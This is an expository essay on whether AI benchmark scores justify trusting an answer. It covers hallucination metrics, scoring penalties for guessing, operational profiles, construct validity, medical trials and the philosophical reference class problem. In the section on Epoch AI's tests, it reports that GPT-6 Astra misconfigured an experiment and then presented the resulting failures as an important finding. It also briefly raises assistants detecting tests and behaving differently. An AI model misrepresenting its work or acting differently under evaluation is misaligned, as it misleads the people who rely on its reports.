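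The AA-Omniscience benchmark makes it possible to separate the two. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions with short factual answers in fields including health and law. Models may not search the web or use other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heat content of a type of coal fuel to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The net score is the percentage of correct responses minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The best of the 36 models tested scored 4.8, and a model that never answered would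 have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

Models have improved a lot since then. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means about 12% of its responses were incorrect. The remaining 9% were partly correct or not attempted. If the model attempted none of that 9%, then 79 of every 91 answers it gave were correct, or about 87%. Counting any partly correct answers as failures would lower that figure.

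Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect responses divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including "I don't know". It is meant to show how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. For Claude Fable 5.2 the rate is about 12/21, or 57%, although only about 12% of its responses were incorrect. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100%, and a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, appears to misread this measure, writing that a model with a rate of roughly 22% had hallucinated on that share of the questions.

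Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on the current version, at 4%, so they give wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions, about a third of Claude Fable 5.2's share. But how often a model's answers are right also depends on how much it knows, so a low hallucination rate alone is not enough to make them believable. A model with a 4% rate that got half the questions right would be wrong on 2% of them, so its accuracy when answering would be 96%. If it got only a tenth right, it would be wrong on 3.6%, and its accuracy when answering would be 74%.

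An earlier version of the benchmark allows a fuller comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the accuracy, hallucination rate and net score of Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other figures below follow from these. In the last row, partly correct answers again count as unanswered.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy) | 50% | 63% |
| Incorrect | about 7.5% | about 19% |
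| Partly correct or not attempted | about 42.5% | about 18% |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 51% |
| Net score | 42 | 43 |
| Accuracy when answering | about 87% | about 77% |

The net scores are almost the same, but about one in eight of Argon's answers was wrong, compared with nearly one in four of GPT-6 Astra's. A user who can check the answers might prefer GPT-6 Astra because it got more questions right, but a user who can't check them has better reason to believe Argon.

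*AA-Omniscience* (2025) also provides some evidence about leaks. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the benchmark's original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. For the new version, it removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, revised faulty ones and added others. It compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with scores on the public questions 0.2 points lower on average. If developers had generally trained their models on the public questions, scores on them should have been higher. The results therefore show little sign of a widespread leak, although an average over 86 models could hide one or two that were trained on the public questions.

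### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

The cautious assistant would come below the original one on a leaderboard that ranks systems by accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such rankings help explain why language models still make things up, although they trace some errors to the first stage of training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 1% chance of guessing right scores higher on average by guessing. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may end up favouring the version that guesses more.

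Accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, can be a poor guide to which model's answers to believe. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 20.8% wrong. So when GPT-5-mini answered, it was right about 43% of the time, twice as often as o4-mini. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

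An old way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is more than "I don't know" earns only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which Kalai and colleagues call the threshold t. With no penalty, t is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, makes t 50%. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise it to 75% and 90%.

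The size of the penalty can change which of the two medical assistants ranks higher. They differ only on the 90 questions that the cautious one declined, of which the original got 50 right and 40 wrong. With a penalty of 1, the original still wins by 900 points to 890, because answers that are about 56% likely to be right gain more points than they lose on average. With a penalty of 3, the cautious assistant wins by 870 to 800. Choosing a penalty therefore means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which depends on the use. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz but decline to answer when errors would do serious harm.

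Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination: a model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The table compares each model's results with and without this check when the question mentioned no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers follow from the scores they report.

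| Model | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

The check made every model's answers more trustworthy but less often accurate, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. The check also helped with penalties of 3 and 9.

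Kalai and colleagues report that the check helped even when the question stated that there was no penalty, but the gains were only one or two percentage points. The procedure in that condition was also different, since the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough either. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better if they had answered nothing. The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring rule favours, but Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under the new rules to test whether they would hallucinate less. Developers plausibly respond to the scores people pay attention to, and some of those scores now reward restraint. In the latest Intelligence Index, for instance, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination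 for another 5%.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together will not add that a wrong answer would be 99 times as bad as a right one would be good. If the stakes were that high, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right, and it would have to infer that threshold from the question.

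## Whether test results carry over to actual use

Even if the assistant's 95% is a sound result, with a correct answer key, no leaked questions and little sampling error, it is still an average over the questions that the test's writers chose. Of the 1,000 questions, 790 were routine, such as the usual dose of a common painkiller, and the assistant got 8 of them wrong, or about 1%. The other 210 were unusual, such as how to change that dose for someone with failing kidneys, and it got 42 of them wrong, or 20%. The overall error rate of 5% applies only to people who ask the two kinds of question in the same proportion as the test.

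In software engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of questions and conditions it meets in a particular use, and how often each occurs. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability depends on this profile as well as on the model. Two groups can use the same model and run into its faults at very different rates.

### Finding faults and estimating failures

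Zhao separates two reasons for testing software. Debug testing looks for faults so that programmers can fix them, so it concentrates on difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in its intended use, so the cases have to resemble that use. Similarly, a driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner watches the learner in conditions meant to resemble everyday driving. The number of failures in debug testing is a poor estimate of how often the system will fail in use, just as the number of failed attempts at reverse parking is a poor estimate of the learner's chance of an accident.

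A program with hundreds of faults can be more reliable than one with three, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults were so obscure that each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year (100/5,000). Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2 failures a year, ten times as many.

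Many AI benchmarks are closer to debug testing. They use hard questions because easy ones would not separate the leading models, and Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy. The error rate on such a test may therefore be much higher than on everyday questions, and someone who asks only simple questions may have better reason to believe the answers than the score suggests.

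### Weighting errors by how often they come up

To estimate failures in use, a tester weights each possible failure by how often the question that triggers it comes up:

probability of failure = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next question is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over every question that users might ask. If the system's answers vary, F(x) can instead be the proportion of its answers to x that are wrong. Nobody can list every possible question, so in practice testers sort questions into groups and use the error rate in each group. For the assistant, this gives:

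error rate = (routine share × 8/790) + (unusual share × 42/210)

The table applies this to the test itself and to two imaginary users. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| | Routine | Unusual | Error rate | Chance of ten right answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test | 79% | 21% | 5.0% | 60% |
| Someone with everyday complaints | 95% | 5% | 2.0% | 82% |
| Someone with a rare illness | 40% | 60% | 12.4% | 27% |

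Both users could read the same 95% on the developer's website, but one would encounter errors at less than half the implied 5% rate and the other at more than twice that rate.

The same method makes hard benchmarks useful for estimating everyday reliability. Testers can include a much larger share of unusual questions than people normally ask, which gives a more precise error rate for those questions, and then weight the results to match the mix people actually ask. But this works only if they publish the results for each group of questions, because nobody could calculate either user's error rate from the total of 950 correct answers. The estimate for the person with a rare illness is also less precise than the benchmark score, since it depends mainly on 210 questions rather than all 1,000. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 16%, compared with about 4% to 6.5% for the whole test.

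Real differences between groups of questions can be even larger. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who took 90% of their questions from the easier set could expect about 87% of the answers to be correct, compared with about 59% for someone with the opposite mix. These mixes are illustrative, as were the ones in the evaluation, because its researchers had not measured how real users divide their questions.

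The main practical difficulty is finding out what mix of questions people actually ask. A company that runs a chatbot has records of these questions, but rare ones may hardly appear, and privacy limits how the company can use the records. Users have at best a rough idea of how unusual their own questions are. Zhao presents the full method as a research programme and has not yet tested it from end to end.

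Reweighting also corrects only for the mix of questions. It works only if the assistant's 20% error rate on the test's unusual questions holds for the unusual questions people actually ask, worded the way they word them, and it may not hold for several reasons.

### Construct validity

A test may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists met this problem early because they can't measure intelligence directly, as they can height. Construct validity is their term for how well a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure.

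Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some or all of their questions from readily available material, which can distort a score in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

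Bean, Kearns and colleagues use GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems discussed earlier, as their worked example. Its creators described it as useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they want more clarity from people who use it to make claims about logical reasoning. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can fail one by misreading it or by miscalculating. A high score is good evidence that the model will solve similar arithmetic problems, but much weaker evidence that it can find the flaw in a legal argument.

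The assistant's developer might similarly say that its test measures medical competence. But if each question came with five possible answers, part of the 95% score would reflect skill at ruling out the wrong ones.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check that goes back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. The scores should also be less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity. The check can expose a benchmark that measures something else, but it is less good at exposing a weakness that all the benchmarks share. If every medical benchmark used examination questions, their scores might agree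 closely and still be a poor guide to how models perform in conversations with patients.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' medical knowledge carries over to conversations with the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and agreed on what the person should do in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action for one or two scenarios. Some participants had to consult one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

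When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, almost exactly the assistant's score. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

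Part of the loss occurred before participants had to decide what to believe. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

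Participants then had to pick out the good suggestions, which was hard. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Someone who believed one of these suggestions at random would have been wrong about two times in three. The 94.9% figure did not measure that risk, because a model could meet the standard by naming one relevant condition among several irrelevant ones.

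Two common kinds of test would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. The researchers also had a language model play the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to the real users' results. This is a reason for caution about Microsoft's diagnostic study, where a language model also played the patient.

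The trial's participants only imagined being ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or less clearly. The three models are also about two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But more medical knowledge alone would not make up for what users leave out. Developers would have to test their systems with real people again to find out whether the gap has closed.

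### The Epic sepsis model

Performance can also drop when a system moves to a new site. The best-known medical case involves a program that is older and much simpler than today's chatbots. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, a test on patients from outside the data its developer had used. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

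Epic had reported that, 76% to 83% of the time, the model would give a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. In Michigan the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Timing seems to explain part of the difference. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the figure rose to 80%. By then doctors have often ordered tests or antibiotics, and the model uses records that include those orders. A model can therefore look accurate by reflecting what doctors already suspect, but a hospital needs the warning earlier. Epic later overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

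A chatbot's developer usually offers the same model everywhere, but brand names, available medicines and official guidelines differ between countries. In the Oxford trial, for example, one model advised a participant in the UK to ring the Australian emergency number. A test written in one country would not reveal such mistakes unless its writers looked for them.

### Changes over time, in wording and between versions

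A score can also go out of date even if the users and their questions stay the same. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tried to track this by asking leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, staff marked several chatbots' answers to 22 questions, some simple and factual and others about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether each answer was accurate, current, balanced and open about its sources, and whether the chatbot's answers stayed materially the same over time.

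Full Fact found that many of the answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed policy changes. Several gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. There were also a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. With only 22 questions, the results are better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of how common they are.

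Random variation between an assistant's answers does not by itself make its average benchmark score misleading. If the assistant gives right answers 95% of the time on a certain mix of questions, people who ask that mix will get right answers 95% of the time, although nobody can predict who will get the wrong ones. A change in the facts is a bigger problem because it can make a right answer wrong even when the assistant has not changed. For example, once a regulator publishes a new warning about two medicines, an answer that earned a point in the test becomes an error.

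In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured variation between runs and the effect of wording in AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one with general research tasks and the other with simulated customer service for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. If a model completes a task in a proportion p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

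Consistency was low for all the models. Accuracy rose considerably over two years, but an overall measure that combined consistency, resistance to disruption and the quality of the models' confidence estimates improved only slightly. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

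Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy, so an agent that failed every task in the same way on each attempt would get a perfect consistency score. Their results therefore cannot show how likely an answer is to be right, but they do show that one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. A user who asked an assistant about two medicines yesterday and confirmed the answer with a pharmacist cannot assume that it will give the same answer today.

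Sensitivity to wording threatens a benchmark score more directly, because test writers usually phrase each question only once, and carefully. Zhao proposes averaging the error rate for each question over the different ways real users phrase it. In an experiment Zhao cites, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of a version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. But we can learn little about ordinary use from this extreme until someone finds out how often people use the worst formats.

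Developers can also change the model, its standing instructions, the documents it searches or the filters on its output, and any of these changes may make an earlier score obsolete. If the developer has updated the assistant since the test, the user needs some reason to think the update did not make the assistant worse.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on its own work. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had about as much background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task, with no human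 help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements in the marking scheme. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who took its word would have been misled, and could have found the error only by examining how it had set up the experiment.

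The following month, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index. Even the best benchmark results therefore did not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

Epoch's work is not typical of other people's, and an average over only 11 tasks, as in the October round, can shift considerably by luck. Benchmark results also vary with the type of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A programmer and a mathematician could therefore have good reason to choose different models.

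### How well benchmarks predict usefulness

A benchmark can predict how well a system will perform in actual use without reproducing the job, much as a school examination can predict who will do well at university. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review three benchmarks based on realistic digital work and expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. They add that the tasks are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs, so a high score would not mean that a system could do a whole job alone.

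One of the three, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the benchmark first appeared, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These newer models also do better on conventional benchmarks, so results on those benchmarks and on freelance projects have improved together. Some of the gain may come from improvements that the Center for AI Safety made to the software around the models.

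Epoch's experience also suggests that large differences in benchmark scores show up in practice. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models by six or seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index. They also did worse on Epoch's own work and struggled even with well-defined tasks.

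This is a good argument for using benchmarks to choose between systems, but it helps much less with deciding whether to believe an answer, which requires knowing how likely the answer is to be right. A benchmark can rank systems correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. If every medical assistant were 15 percentage points less accurate in use than in tests, the one with the highest score would still be the best, but if it scored 95% in tests, it would be right only 80% of the time in use. Claude Fable 5 had the highest success rate on the Remote Labor Index and still failed on 84% of the projects.

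### What local testing adds

The most direct way to find the right probability is to test a system on the work it will do, with the people who will use it. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, recommends that newsrooms do this. OpenAI emphasised GPT-5's better visual reasoning when it released the model. The article found GPT-5 slightly better than before at establishing who took a photo, when and where. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an earlier OpenAI model at working out a photo's location. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but a newsroom that relied on a general claim about visual reasoning would still risk choosing the wrong tool for one of these tasks.

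A pharmacy chain that wanted to offer the medical assistant to its customers could collect several hundred of their questions in the original wording, put them to the version it planned to use and have pharmacists mark the answers. The result would reflect the customers' own mix of questions, their way of asking and the local medicines and guidelines. Using real questions would also make it harder for the assistant to detect the test and behave differently. To catch problems like those in the Oxford trial, the chain would need to let customers hold whole conversations with the assistant and then ask them what they understood and what they would do.

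The chain would have to decide in advance what result is good enough. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a version of its billing-dispute chatbot only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. About 120 independent conversations with no serious failure would be enough, by the 3/n rule for tests without errors. Most companies could afford that test, and might be able to afford repeating it after each major update. But ruling out very rare, deadly errors would take tens of thousands of trials, which few pharmacies could mark by hand.

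The chain could also combine public and local tests. It could take the error rates for routine and unusual questions from the benchmark and the proportion of each from its own records, then grade a smaller sample of answers to check that those rates hold for its customers. If the assistant got 20% of the benchmark's unusual questions wrong but 35% of the customers' unusual questions wrong, reweighting the benchmark results alone would not be enough.

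Someone who asks an AI system a single question about two medicines cannot do this testing themselves. They would have to rely on a pharmacy, hospital or regulator that had tested the same version of the system with similar people, and the result would still be an average over all the questions those people asked.

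## From average accuracy to one particular claim

Suppose the assistant's 95% accuracy carries over to the questions people actually ask. It is still an average over answers about doses, rashes, coughs and other topics, and the user with the two medicines has only one answer. Whether 95% is the right probability for that answer depends on which other answers it should be grouped with.

### The reference class problem

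A reference class is a group of cases whose success rate someone applies to a single case. Every case belongs to many such groups, and their rates often differ. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and in 2007 Alan Hájek argued that it arises on every leading account of probability, not only the one that treats probabilities as frequencies.

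Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, use a well-known example about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only 10 paid. Ten of those present were Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% if we treat him as a scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the figures give Alfred away. The 9 scouts and 2 Canadians who paid would make 11 people, so one of the 10 payers must have been both. With 12 payers the puzzle stands.)

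The assistant's answer about the two medicines raises the same difficulty. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 test questions were about the medicine the user already takes, and 5 of those were about taking it with something else.

| Reference class | Questions | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medical questions | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.2% |
| Questions about the user's first medicine | 120 | 117 | 97.5% | 93% to 99% |
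| Questions about taking medicines together | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| Questions about taking the first medicine with another | 5 | 4 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| Questions about this exact pair | 0 | – | – | – |

The cases in a narrower class are more like the user's question, but fewer of them have been tested, so the class's success rate is less certain. Roth and Tolbert describe the same trade-off in life insurance. An insurer estimating the chance that a customer named Alice will die within a year can't restrict the comparison to people exactly like Alice, because there are none.

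The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class with reliable data, but that rule is not enough here. Five questions are too few, so the user has to widen the class, either to all questions about this medicine, where accuracy is 97.5%, or to all questions about drug combinations, where it is 70%. Most people would prefer the second, because knowing what a drug does is different from knowing how it affects another drug. But that is a judgement about pharmacology, which the five questions can't confirm or refute.

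More testing helps only up to a point. Measuring the assistant's accuracy on combinations of medicines to within three percentage points would take about 900 questions on that topic, which is feasible. But 1,000 medicines form 499,500 pairs, so asking about each pair even once would take nearly half a million questions.

### Warnings and reassurances

What the answer claims also matters. "They are safe together" should be judged by how often the assistant's reassurances are right, separately from its warnings. One kind of claim can be right far more often than the other, even if the assistant is equally good at judging harmful and harmless pairs.

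To see this, set aside the 70% for a moment. Suppose the assistant is right about 95% of the pairs that interact dangerously and 95% of the pairs that don't, and that 2% of all pairs interact. Out of 10,000 pairs, 200 interact and 9,800 do not:

| | Pairs that interact | Pairs that don't | Share of these answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They interact" | 190 | 490 | 190/680, or 28% |
| "They are safe together" | 10 | 9,310 | 9,310/9,320, or 99.9% |

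Bayes' rule gives the same result without counting pairs. It combines how often the assistant warns about each type of pair with how common each type is:

P(interact | warning) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

Most of the warnings are false because harmless pairs outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless pairs produces more warnings than correctly flagging 95% of the harmful ones. The same effect helps explain why only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's model had sepsis. A warning is still useful because it raises the probability of an interaction from 2% to 28%, which is a good reason to ring a pharmacist.

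The 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, since 98% of pairs are safe anyway. A program that answered "safe" to every question would be 98% accurate, which is more accurate than the assistant, but it would miss all 200 interactions, while the assistant misses 10.

Overall accuracy doesn't determine that number. Another assistant might recognise only half of the harmful pairs but 96% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy would also be about 95%, and its reassurances would be right 98.9% of the time, but it would miss 100 interactions instead of 10. A developer who wants people to believe the assistant's reassurances should therefore publish its success rates on harmful and harmless pairs separately.

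The answer also depends on how common interactions are. If the user's first medicine interacts with 30% of other medicines, reassurances about it are right 97.8% of the time and warnings 89% of the time. People may also ask mainly about pairs they have some reason to worry about, so the operational profile matters here too. Someone who applies Bayes' rule therefore still faces the reference class problem, because they have to decide whether to use the rate of interactions among all pairs, among the pairs that people ask about, or among the pairs that include this medicine.

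### The generality problem

Process reliabilists face a version of this problem when they say that a reliable process justifies a belief. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The particular events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so only a type of process, which can happen many times, has a success rate. But Smith's belief comes from a visual process, an indoor process, a process of classifying trees by leaf shape, and a process of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). Some of these types are much more reliable than others, and until reliabilists specify the right one, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

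Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must select types by a principle, so that nobody can choose a type case by case to get the verdict they want. The types it selects must have success rates that fit plausible judgements about which beliefs are justified. It must also stay true to reliabilism, which rules out a type such as "belief based on good evidence".

Very narrow types fail the second requirement. Suppose Smith recognises an elm by the tiny notches on its leaves. Jones notices the same notches, counts them, divides by six and gets nine, which Jones believes for no reason to be the magic number of elms, and so concludes that the tree is an elm. Suppose also that only elms have leaves that look exactly like this. If the type includes only beliefs that start from that look and end in "this is an elm", it is perfectly reliable for both of them, although Jones is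 using numerology. Conee and Feldman examine types drawn from common sense, psychology and conversational context, find none that works, and conclude that process reliabilism fails.

That conclusion may prove too much. Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who reflects on whether a belief came from a reliable source also has to pick out a type of process. The user who reasons from the assistant's score has to make this choice. "Believing an AI system", "believing this assistant" and "believing this assistant about taking medicines together" all describe what the user is about to do, and at least two of them have different success rates on the test.

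### Buijsman's case for local reliability

After reliabilists settle on a type of process, they must still decide which of its uses to count. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman thinks the usual discussion overlooks this second choice. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2023), he notes that reliabilists generally count every use, and argues that AI systems show why this is a mistake.

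A user who cannot see a picture might believe whatever label an image-recognition program gives it. The program was over 90% accurate on its developer's test, but Buijsman argues that virtually every such program is unreliable over all possible inputs. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and the program usually cannot answer "nonsense". Tiny changes to a normal picture of a bus can make the program label it an ostrich. Programs can also misclassify realistic photographs. In one experiment, a program that recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions misclassified 97% of their possible poses, labelling a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute and an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Programs can also fail when the world changes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, programs that had forecast demand well became badly wrong, and fraud detectors flagged people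 for suddenly buying garden equipment, as many honest customers were doing.

People can sometimes be justified in believing such programs, which do well on the kinds of input they usually receive. If this required reliability over all possible inputs, nobody could ever be justified in believing them. So reliability must depend on success over a smaller range of inputs. Buijsman's examples are several years old and newer programs handle many of them better, but the argument requires only a system that does much better on some kinds of input than on others. The assistant is such a system, since it scores 70% on questions about combinations and 97.5% on questions about one medicine.

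Buijsman limits the range to inputs similar to the actual one and beliefs with similar contents. The example for inputs is commercial software that classified people as men or women from photographs of their faces. It was about 99% accurate for white men but 65.3% accurate for the group on which it did worst, when guessing would give 50%. If the photograph shows a white man, the relevant cases are mostly photographs of other white men, so the user's belief is justified. If it shows a Black woman, the relevant cases are faces on which the software often fails, so the belief is unjustified. A user who sees only the word "man" or "woman" cannot tell whether their belief is justified.

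This case also counts against the alternative of measuring reliability in normal circumstances. Nearly all the faces were normal, and the developers intended the software for everyone. Its accuracy depended on who appeared in its training photographs, most of which showed white men.

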